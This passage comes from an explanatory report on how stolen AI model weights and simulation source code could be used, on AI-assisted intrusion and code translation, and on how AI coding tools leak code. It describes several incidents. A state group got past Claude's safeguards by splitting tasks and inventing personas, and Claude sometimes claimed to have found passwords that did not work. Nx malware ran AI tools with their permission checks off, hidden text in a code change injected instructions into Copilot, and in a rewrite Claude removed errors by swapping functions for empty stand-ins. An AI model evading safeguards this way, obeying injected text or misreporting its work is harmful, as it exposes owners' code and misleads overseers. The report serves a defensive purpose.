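| 2 | 2 TB | 2 | 5.6 TB | 5 |
| 1 | 1 TB | 1 | 2.8 TB | 3 |
| ½ | 0.5 TB | 1 | 1.4 TB | 2 |

These are minimums, and K3 at two bytes per weight would leave almost no room for anything else in five servers. K3 uses less than 4% of its weights for any one token, but the selection varies from token to token, so all the weights have to be available.

The spare memory limits how many people can use the model at once, because the chips must also hold a record of each conversation. At 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure that varies a lot between designs, a coding agent that has read 100,000 tokens of source code needs 10 gigabytes for its record, so the two servers can handle about 25 such conversations at once. A thousand would need about nine more servers for memory alone, and probably more to keep the answers fast. Two servers would be enough for a small intelligence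 or weapons team, but a company selling the stolen model as a service would need a data centre.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the latest adjustments, their running averages and a more precise copy of the weights, as well as the weights themselves. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes, or 15 servers, plus working space. Another method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. O'Brien and colleagues used both methods in their attacks.

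The method that needs less computation suits a thief who wants to remove refusals or teach the model a narrow task. A thief who wants to improve the model overall would need far more computation. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. If the model uses 100 billion weights at a time and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 15 servers would need almost five months to train it on another trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 times as many tokens. Limits on access to chips therefore hinder a thief who wants to develop a stolen model much more than one who only wants to use it.

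The thief also needs software that can split the model across many chips. Moonshot published some of its software for this along with K3's weights, including a library for communication between chips, according to The Decoder. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would have to adapt public tools like these to that model's architecture. Good engineers could do that, but it might take weeks, and other models soon catch up with a stolen one.

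### How fast a stolen model loses its value

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as the best one on sale. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched its score, followed 64 days later. A thief who copied Fable 5.1 on its first day would have had about two months before equally good weights were free to download. Anthropic itself had also surpassed Fable 5.1 by about then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 points on a general capability index in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the same publication, put its successor at 174 in November.

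Other comparisons suggest that a stolen model would keep its lead over open-weight models for longer. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind that index, found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train for questions they haven't seen, so the private-test figure may be the better guide to what a stolen model would add in real work.

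Closed models keep their lead over open-weight models longer in hacking, the capability an intelligence service may want most. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 only matched the best closed models from that spring. A general score can hide this gap. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at release on general capability, but in UK AISI and CAISI tests on 41 known flaws, it never took full control of a program, while the best American models did so for about 20.

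All these figures are measured from a model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before that, so a thief who copies an unreleased model gains that time as well. A stolen model also keeps working after it loses its lead. For example, one that can find flaws in old industrial software will go on finding them for as long as the software stays in use. But the thief no longer has an advantage over people who stole nothing, which was most of the reason to take the risk.

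A state that wants to keep up with the leading developers therefore gains more from lasting access to a developer's network, like that alleged in the PRODAS case, than from any single copy of the weights. But it must move terabytes out of the network again for each new version, which gives the owner another chance to notice the theft.

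## How AI assistance changes the use of stolen code

Anyone can rent a capable AI model or download an open-weight one, so a thief can benefit from AI without stealing a model. The coding agents that engineers use could also help a thief break into a software company, understand its source code, port the code to other hardware and disguise its origin. They would help much more with some of these steps than with others.

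### Getting in

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

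The institute had left a weak path for models to find in its earlier test networks, but it left none in this one. The institute and SpecterOps, a security company, spent five months building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April.

The test was easier than a real break-in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. For a software company, the missing security team probably matters most. A model that spends 15 hours trying things out may well cause the kind of odd activity that gave away F5's intruders, but a company that takes days to follow up an alert could lose its source code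 before anyone investigates.

The safeguards may not be an obstacle for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the gap holds, a comparable model that anyone can download will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. RAND's weakest grade of attacker has up to $1,000 to spend on an operation, enough for five median runs.

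AI models look less capable in tests on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation conducted with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Spies have already used a coding agent in real intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 technology, financial, chemical and government organisations in September 2025. MITRE, an American organisation that catalogues attack methods, says the operators split each attack into small tasks and invented personas to get past the model's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that 80–90% of the work was automated and that Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

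Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic says Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. This evidence comes from one company's view of its own service. But Claude also analysed the data it collected, which would help someone looking for source code. Hackers who copy a whole file server could have an AI pick out the solver and its tests from thousands of folders without an engineer's help.

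### Understanding what was stolen

The analysis of fast16 illustrates what AI adds to skilled people's work. Zero Day reports that two researchers who had been stuck for years used AI to establish that the tool tampered with programs for high-precision calculation. But it took Symantec's experts to determine which programs those were and what the numbers meant.

The AI Security Institute timed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a small reverse-engineering puzzle, giving it an executable but no source code. The model had to write a disassembler, which turns machine instructions into readable text. It finished in 10 minutes 22 seconds at a cost of $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Digital Today reports that a human expert might need about 12 hours, which would make the model roughly 70 times as fast. A commercial engineering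 solver is far larger than this puzzle and has no known solution to check the work against.

This result weakens both the owner's protection and the incentive to steal source code. If AI makes executables easier to read, a thief can learn more from any customer's copy, so having the source code adds less. The names and comments in the source code would still help an AI, as they help a person.

AI also finds security flaws in source code. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched the source code of widely used programs. The organisers had planted 70 flaws, and the teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved a great deal since then.

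Intertek (2026), a testing company, reports that teams in a British trial spent a month using frontier models to scan the source code of nine government organisations. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks searching its own cloud systems in a similar way and found an unnoticed setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Neither the contest nor the trials tested the same model on the same program with and without the program's source code, so they don't show how much a thief gains from the stolen code rather than from the AI. The trials do show that an owner can run the same search as a thief, and the owner has the code first. This helps only if the owner also fixes the flaws it finds. F5, for example, already knew about the flaws on the list that intruders stole from it.

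Finding flaws is a small part of understanding a simulation program. AI can explain that a routine multiplies a force by 0.1 and compare that with the published literature, but it can only guess why the developers chose 0.1 if they never wrote down the reason.

### Two rewrites by coding agents

The strongest evidence that AI could help a thief comes from companies that have used it to rewrite their own programs. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent.

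| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig, 535,496 lines | TypeScript |
| Result in Rust | about 780,000 lines by July | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | about $165,000 at list prices | about $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one to two years |

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes first spending about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each pattern in the old language should look in Rust. After a trial on three files, he had Claude translate all 1,448. One copy of the model translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. At peak, about 64 copies were running at once.

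The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner divided among the copies of Claude. At one stage Claude removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change its instructions. The number of failing test files then fell from 972 in the first full run to 23 two days later.

Sumner merged the new version once it passed every test, including more than a million checks on each type of computer, but he later had to fix 19 faults that the translation had introduced. In one of them, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used at least 2,048. The program compiled and ran, but the number of long file names it could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. A wrong constant in a solver would be harder to spot, because the program would keep running and print a slightly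 wrong stress value.

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime to Rust more slowly, replacing one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, drove the project and put in about three weeks of his own time, according to Engineer's Codex (2026) in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite this size would have been impractical for anyone before coding agents.

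Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). The popular version of this story, with one engineer and a large AI bill, leaves them out. Even with their help, no human read all 800,000 lines.

Bun's translation cost about 31 cents per original line. At that rate, a thief could have a million-line solver translated for about $310,000. A state can easily afford that, so the cost of translation no longer protects the owner much.

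### What the owners had that a thief lacks

A thief may have excellent engineers, but they would be seeing the program for the first time. Sumner, by contrast, wrote the first version of Bun himself. When a copy of Claude reviewing the code objected to a change, he could tell whether the objection was right. He also compared much of the old and new code side by side. Toub was working on his own employer's product, with the people who had built it close by.

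Knowing the new language matters less when AI translates the code. Danjou describes translating a program into Rust without being able to write Rust. He says this is possible because a translation keeps decisions already made, and the hard lessons are in the program's behaviour and its tests.

A thief may get the tests along with the source code, since developers often keep them together. Bun's tests would have been ideal for a thief because they are in a third language, TypeScript, and so work whatever language Bun itself is in. A thief who has no tests can still run the stolen program and the new version on the same input and compare the results. In both rewrites, the old program served as the specification in this way. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, and a thief would be less likely than the owner to know where to look for it.

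A program's users, who help find problems in new versions, are harder to steal than its code. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and some tried the new version before its official release. GitHub published 135 releases during its rewrite, so it could learn of problems early. A weapons laboratory with a stolen solver has perhaps a few dozen users to find problems.

Thieves also have to choose where to run the AI. If they upload stolen source code to a hosted coding agent, the agent's developer may keep a record of it and could close the account, as Anthropic did with the espionage group. Running an open-weight model on their own machines avoids both risks. The output would be somewhat worse, though the best open-weight models are now close to the closed ones at coding. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had a model that wasn't yet on sale.

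### Why a solver is harder to check

Most tests for Bun and the Copilot software, neither of which computes physics, have an exact answer, such as whether a file contains the right text. A physics solver's answers are long decimal numbers, and a correct translation can change them.

Computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added affects the last digits of the sum. In the usual number format, a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, it gets 0.6. A solver adapted for different hardware divides the work differently among the processors, so it adds up the forces in a different order.

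The difference usually stays tiny. But a thin metal tube in a simulated crash may fold left or right, and a difference in the last digit can determine which. The two runs then give visibly different results, and both may be valid. Whoever checks the translation has to decide how much difference to accept. A tolerance of 5% would allow many harmless variations, but also errors as large as some of those fast16 introduced.

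The owner's engineers know from experience which models are this sensitive. They can also compare the new version with crash tests, whereas the thief usually has only the old program's output. A good match between the two programs' output would show that the translation is faithful, but both could still be wrong for a problem the owner never tested.

Work on scientific code has been cautious for this reason. At Argonne National Laboratory, Dhruv and Dubey built CodeScribe in 2024, a tool to help translate a Fortran program for particle collisions into C++. They kept a developer in charge of the conversion because they couldn't assume the AI's output was correct. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so this example is weak evidence of how large a program AI could now translate, but the result is still difficult to check.

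A thief who wants to move a stolen solver to domestic chips can use AI to write much of the code, and so needs fewer programmers. Checking the code still takes people who understand the physics, and their availability may now limit the project.

### Why steal it if AI can write it?

One can also argue that AI makes source code less worth stealing. The basic method behind LS-DYNA and a working program have been public since the 1970s, and textbooks and papers describe many of the later improvements. If a coding agent can use these to write a working solver for a few hundred thousand dollars, a state has little reason to risk an intrusion.

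This is more plausible for a physics solver than for most software, because an agent can check its own work without the owner's help. It can run problems with known answers, such as the pressed aluminium block, and check that the results obey conservation of energy.

So far, however, AI has reduced the work of translating existing software more than the work of inventing new software. Engineer's Codex argues that agents do well at rewrites because the existing program defines what the new one should do, and that new software is harder because people often have to discover what they want by trial and error. Danjou still calls starting from scratch "an excellent way to kill your project". A thief with source code only has to translate it, while an honest competitor working from papers has to start from scratch. On this evidence, AI may for now have made stolen source code more useful, because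 more thieves have the resources to adapt it.

That could change as AI models improve, but even a much better model couldn't reproduce some parts of a simulation program. Papers seldom include the corrections developers made after customers' simulations failed, or the private material data and test results, which a thief of source code may lack too. An AI-written solver also won't necessarily read a car maker's existing input models or give the same answers as before. A commercial buyer would insist on both, though a weapons laboratory might not care.

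A thief could also combine the two approaches. Cracked executables of the kind Xiang Li sold are cheap, and a thief with one can check a new solver's answers against an established program's, which reduces the need for the source code. The thief would still lack the information in the owner's test results, defect records and material data, so those files become more valuable relative to the source code as AI improves. Owners who guard their code repository closely but leave test results on an ordinary shared drive are giving the stronger protection to the files that need it less, or soon will be.

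### How a rewrite can hide copying

An owner who suspects that a competitor has copied its source code looks for details that two programmers are unlikely to produce independently, such as the same odd names, comments or spelling mistakes. Translating the code into another programming language changes the text of every line, and AI has made this easy enough that a thief might do it just to disguise the copying.

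A close translation of code into another language still contains plenty of evidence of its source. Sumner shows a function from Bun before and after translation. The names are nearly the same, the steps come in the same order, and a comment several lines long is identical. He wanted the translation to be this close so that his team could recognise its own code.

A looser translation can look completely different from the original. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used AI to translate Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They weren't trying to hide anything, but they used public benchmarks of the agent's performance to guide the changes, so the result didn't have to follow the original line by line. A side-by-side comparison of the two texts might show little in common.

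The further the new version departs from the original, the harder it is for the thief to trace a wrong answer back to the line that caused it. This is a real problem in a solver, where wrong answers can look reasonable.

A program's behaviour is harder to disguise than its text. Claude's translation of Bun, for example, carried over an old off-by-one error. A translated solver might likewise fail on the same unusual input as the original, or use the same unpublished constant. An owner who obtains the suspect program can test it on such inputs without seeing its source code. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because any good solver should give correct answers.

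Even a shared mistake can have an innocent explanation. Livermore gave DYNA3D away for a decade, and a rival could lawfully have built on it and inherited its faults. To rule this out, LS-DYNA's owner would need to find a shared fault that its own developers introduced after they left the laboratory. It needs dated records of who changed what to show where the fault came from, and those records also help to prove copying in court.

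## How AI coding tools can leak source code, and how to use them safely

The owner of a simulation program can use the same coding agents as a thief, but its engineers then send parts of the source code to another company every working day. Contracts usually allow this, but each session creates copies outside the code repository. The account, the model and sometimes a single click determine who may read those copies and how long they are kept.

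### Where the code goes

Suppose an engineer asks Anthropic's Claude Code why a simulated bolt passes through a plate instead of stopping. The agent runs on the engineer's computer, but the model it uses runs on a server. The agent searches the repository for the contact routine, opens the files that look relevant and sends their text to the model with the question. The model may then return an instruction to open another file or run a test, and the agent sends back the result. If the agent opens five files of 2,000 lines each, at roughly ten tokens a line, it sends about 100,000 tokens of source code to explain one fault.

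According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code encrypts this traffic on its way to the server. The web version copies the whole repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic runs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds a longer-lived copy, which a company's administrators can use to audit what their staff did. A business customer's session can therefore leave up to five copies:

| Copy | Where it is | How long it lasts by default |
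|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Anthropic's servers | 30 days |
| Session transcript | The engineer's computer | 30 days |
| Transcript for administrators | Anthropic's audit service | 6 years |
| Transcript sent with the feedback command | Anthropic's servers | 5 years |
| Transcript shared after a satisfaction survey | Anthropic's servers | Up to 6 months |

The copy on the engineer's computer is easy to overlook. It is stored as unencrypted text in the home folder, so any program running under that account can read any source code it contains, even if the repository is on a better-protected machine.

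The last two copies exist only if the engineer agrees to send them. Before uploading a transcript after a survey, Claude Code removes API keys and access tokens in formats it recognises, but it leaves the source code unchanged. The feedback command can also open a report in a public GitHub repository. A company can turn off both features for all staff.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, by default no employee can read what business customers send to its most capable models. If an automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and Anthropic records the access in a log that the reviewer can't alter. A team that simulates explosives or armour may trigger such flags more often than one that simulates car doors, so a reviewer may be more likely to read its code.

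### What the providers' terms allow

Terms differ most between personal and business accounts. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

| Provider | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on sessions if the user allows it, and then keeps them for 5 years; otherwise keeps them for 30 days | No training unless the customer opts in; normally keeps sessions for 30 days |
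| OpenAI | May train on sessions unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in; can keep nothing for eligible API customers |
| GitHub | May train on sessions unless the user opts out | No training; the customer's data agreement governs the rest |

The employee, not the employer, chooses the settings on a personal account. An engineer who opens a solver routine with a private Claude subscription could leave a copy with Anthropic for five years, about 60 times as long as the business default, and the company's own contract would not apply to that copy. Even a careful user can miss a setting. For example, switching off training in ChatGPT doesn't change OpenAI's separate control for training on full Codex environments (the whole project that its coding agent works in).

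Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers once it has replied. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks under these agreements, and some features store data even for customers who have zero retention. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until someone deletes them or they expire, and it warns these customers not to rely on the system to block such features.

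How long a provider keeps data can also depend on the model. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, on every platform, for the six models listed in its *Covered Models*. The list includes Claude Fable 5.2 but not Claude Opus 5.5, so a team with zero retention loses it when it switches from Opus to Fable, although an administrator normally has to accept the change first. Anthropic says it keeps the data because some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one works.

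OpenAI thinks it can find such patterns without keeping the data. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that it would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic has since announced a different solution, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring records can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Until this is widely available, some customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

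All these arrangements apply only after the model has answered. The source code still has to reach the provider's computers for the model to read it. A customer that stores the monitoring records itself also has to protect them, because they contain a large amount of its source code.

### Leaks that a contract doesn't prevent

The best-documented attack through developers' AI tools began with Nx, a free program for building and testing software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. On 21 August 2025, the Nx project introduced an automated workflow with a security flaw. *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* reports that the project soon removed the workflow from the main version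 of its code, but the attacker got in through an outdated branch that still contained it.

Five days later the attacker published malicious versions of Nx. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that they were available for just over five hours. On each computer that installed one, the malware searched for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what it found to GitHub under the victim's own account. If it found an AI coding tool, such as Claude or Gemini, it also prompted the tool to look for files worth stealing. Hive Pro, a security company, says the malware ran these tools with their permission checks turned off.

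An AI tool can search for files by description, while ordinary malware needs a list of names and patterns. The tool's searches also look normal, because the developer uses it to search files all day. But the malware also had its own file search, so it's unclear how much the AI tools added.

In the second phase of the attack, the thieves used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*. Hive Pro puts the number at more than 6,700 and adds that many stolen tokens still worked days later. Few solver developers would use Nx for the physics, but they might well use it for a web interface, and an engineer who works on both could expose the solver's source code.

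Prompt injection can leak source code without the victim installing anything. In 2025 the security company Legit Security showed that hidden text in a proposed code change could make GitHub's Copilot Chat search a reader's private repositories and send what it found to an outsider. The assistant had the same access as the person using it, so the attacker didn't need access to the repositories. GitHub blocked this method that August. This was a researcher's demonstration rather than a theft, but it used features available to ordinary customers.

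Solver teams often receive material from outsiders. For example, a customer whose simulation crashes sends in the input model, a text file that may contain thousands of lines of comments. If an engineer asks an agent to find the fault, the agent reads those comments, and it probably also has the solver's source code open.

Staff can also leak material themselves by entering it into chatbots. Samsung restricted the use of AI chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. In October 2025 the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian government body, confirmed that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet containing personal data, with more than 12,000 rows, to ChatGPT that March. People who do this are usually trying to finish a task, so if an employer bans chatbots without approving an alternative, staff may just use them on their phones.

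In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published source code when it released a version of Claude Code with a file that let anyone recover about 512,000 lines of the program's source. It blamed human error in packaging and said no customer data had leaked. Copies spread immediately, and programmers soon used AI to rewrite the program in another language. A solver's owner could make a similar mistake by shipping an executable with debugging information left in, or an installer that includes a source folder.

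### Two disputes over unpublished work

In 2026, two groups of researchers asked whether unpublished work they had shared with an AI tool had reached the company that made the tool. Neither case involved engineering source code, but a company that owns a solver would have the same worry about a new algorithm.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They used several AI tools and put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its own system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the same area. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster says that before the announcement, OpenAI staff told him the model didn't look up user data,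 but didn't answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained it on his sessions. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company's researchers and agents saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public. It acknowledges that OpenAI started on 1 September because of rumours that someone had solved such problems, and that OpenAI later traced the rumours to the pair. The company also said at first that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later it told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

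The second denial is much stronger, but it covers only part of the project. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates the pair's breakthrough to 15 August, so the most valuable drafts probably fall within the two months, though the earlier ones don't. OpenAI also points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes a software executive who believes that all AI companies read users' chats and copy ideas, but that is an outsider's opinion. Nothing public shows that the drafts reached OpenAI's model, but the denial rests on OpenAI's word.

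De-identifying data does little to protect source code, because removing the author's name from a proof or a contact algorithm leaves the work itself intact. Willison complains that AI companies don't explain what using data to improve a model means in practice. He also suggests that a rumour can be enough to expose a solution, because anyone who hears that one exists can set thousands of agents to look for it, even if a retention agreement covers the original data.

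The second dispute began on 23 September, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

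Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic's terms do allow it to train on transcripts from personal accounts if the users agree, so it may have meant only the model or the transcripts in this case. Two groups searching DNA databases could also find the same pattern independently, so similar results don't establish that anything passed from one group to the other.

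An outsider can rarely tell whether a model was trained on a particular company's code, since only the provider knows what went into the training. A solver's owner can at least record which files its staff sent, when, and under which terms. If a competitor later produces the same algorithm, the owner can check those records to see whether its staff had sent it to the AI provider.

### Hosted or self-run models

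The owner of sensitive code can use a hosted model on ordinary business terms, negotiate special terms, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Only the last option keeps the source code off the provider's computers, but it usually means accepting a weaker model.

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, gives an idea of the price. On Amazon's own coding test it passed 65% of tasks, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI (December 2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Suppose that a team gives its agents 1,000 tasks a month, that Opus costs $5 per task, and that an engineer needs an hour, at $100, to finish each task the model fails:

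| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the model | $5,000 | $500 |
| Failed tasks | 150 | 350 |
| Cost of finishing them | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $35,500 |

In this example, the cheaper model costs $15,500 more overall. Ergo saves money only if an engineer can deal with each failure for less than $22.50, or in under about 13 minutes. Unnoticed failures would cost even more.

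The tenfold saving may also disappear on a company's own hardware, which costs the same whether or not anyone is using it. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a server with eight AI chips costs about $17,000 a month, more than three times what this team would pay for Opus. A larger team could spread that cost over more people.

Another candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which beat Ergo on two coding tests. Running a Chinese model on an isolated machine doesn't send source code to China, but some defence customers may forbid it anyway. Any downloaded model could also have hidden behaviour.

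Few teams need the same level of protection for all their code. Documentation and the user interface can go to a hosted model on business terms. Most of the solver can go to a hosted model with zero data retention, if the owner accepts the provider's promises. The newest algorithms, the defect database, customers' input models and measured material data should go only to a model the team runs itself. The drawback is that an agent works best when it can see the tests and known faults, which are among the files that would help a thief most.

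### A setup procedure for a solver team

1. **Sort the files.** Decide which model may read each part of the repository. Get legal advice first on controlled code, since sending it to a provider may count as an export.

2. **Provide approved accounts.** Give every engineer a business account and block personal ones on work computers. Make the approved tool good enough that people don't want to go around it.

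3. **Check the settings.** Get the retention and training terms in writing for each model and feature the team will use. Switch off feedback reports and transcript sharing, and check again whenever the team changes models.

4. **Limit what the agent can reach.** Run it in a virtual machine that contains only the files for the current task. Keep passwords and tokens for other repositories off that machine, so that malware or a planted instruction finds less to take.

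5. **Control its connections.** Let the agent contact the model and an internal store of approved packages, and nothing else by default. A rule against installing any version less than three days old would have kept out the malicious Nx releases, which were gone within hours. Allow exceptions for urgent security fixes.

6. **Separate outsiders' files.** Examine customers' input models and bug reports in a session without the solver's source code. If the agent needs both, use a self-run model with no internet access.

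7. **Collect the transcripts.** Move them from engineers' computers to a restricted archive and delete the local copies after a few days.

8. **Inspect each release.** Compare the list of files in the package with the list for the previous version, and have a person approve anything new.

9. **Practise cancelling access.** Time how long it takes to revoke every token on one engineer's machine. The Nx thieves could make repositories public because stolen tokens went on working.

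### Keeping code of doubtful origin out

AI tools can also bring in someone else's source code. A model may reproduce restrictively licensed code from its training data. An agent with web access may copy from a repository that looks public but contains stolen files, and there were thousands of these after the Nx attack. A new employee may paste in a routine from a former employer and ask the agent to rewrite it, and the result will look like original work.

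The reviewer of each substantial change should therefore ask where its method came from. For a material model, the engineer should be able to name the paper, textbook or in-house derivation behind the formula. Reviewers should look especially closely at any constant that nobody can explain. An AI may have made it up, in which case it may be wrong, or it may come from another company's program, since developers often arrive at such values through years of private testing.

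Automated tools can compare new code with public repositories and flag close matches. They will miss a loose translation, and they can't search a competitor's private code. Archived transcripts help in these cases because they show what the engineer gave the agent and which files or web pages the agent read. A team that deletes every transcript to prevent leaks also destroys its best evidence that it wrote the code honestly.

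If a reviewer finds code that may be stolen, the team should stop using it, preserve the records and call a lawyer before anyone changes it. Asking an agent to rewrite the code would leave the copied method in the program and could look like an attempt to hide the copying. After consulting the lawyer, the team can have someone who hasn't seen the code write a replacement from published sources, in a new agent session that has no access to the original.

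## What export controls and trade-secret law can do about theft

Export controls require permission to send certain software or know-how abroad, and they mostly restrain people who hold it lawfully. Trade-secret law can punish the thief, but only after the owner has discovered the theft and can prove it. Both matter to owners, because their staff can break export law by accident and the outcome of a later court case may depend on records kept before the theft.

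### Classifying a program

In the United States, the exporter classifies its own program and answers for any mistake. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Check the military list, which the State Department runs under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A program on it needs a licence for almost any destination. PRODAS, the projectile program that Iranian hackers allegedly stole, belongs here.
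2. Check the dual-use list, for items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each entry has a control number, such as 3D991, where 3 means electronics and D means software.
3. If no entry fits, put the program in the residual class, EAR99.
4. Look up the destination. The control number determines which countries need a licence. EAR99 software can go to most countries without one, but not to embargoed countries such as Iran.
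5. Check the user against the government's lists, above all the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.
6. Ask what the program is for. Work on missiles or nuclear weapons can require a licence even for EAR99 software.
7. Look for exceptions. The most important is for published software, which the EAR don't cover at all, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

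Livermore put DYNA3D in the public domain without restrictions, so the version it released should count as published. LS-DYNA has many users, but it doesn't count as published because they hold their copies under licence.

Ansys' *Export Control Compliance* classifies all of the company's products as EAR99 except those it lists as exceptions, and LS-DYNA isn't among them.

| Product | Class | What an export needs |
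|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA and most others | EAR99 | Usually no licence, unless the country, user or use requires one |
| HFSS and about 20 other electronics tools | 3D991 | The same checks, plus any that come with the control number |
| Underwater Shock Analysis | ITAR | A State Department licence |

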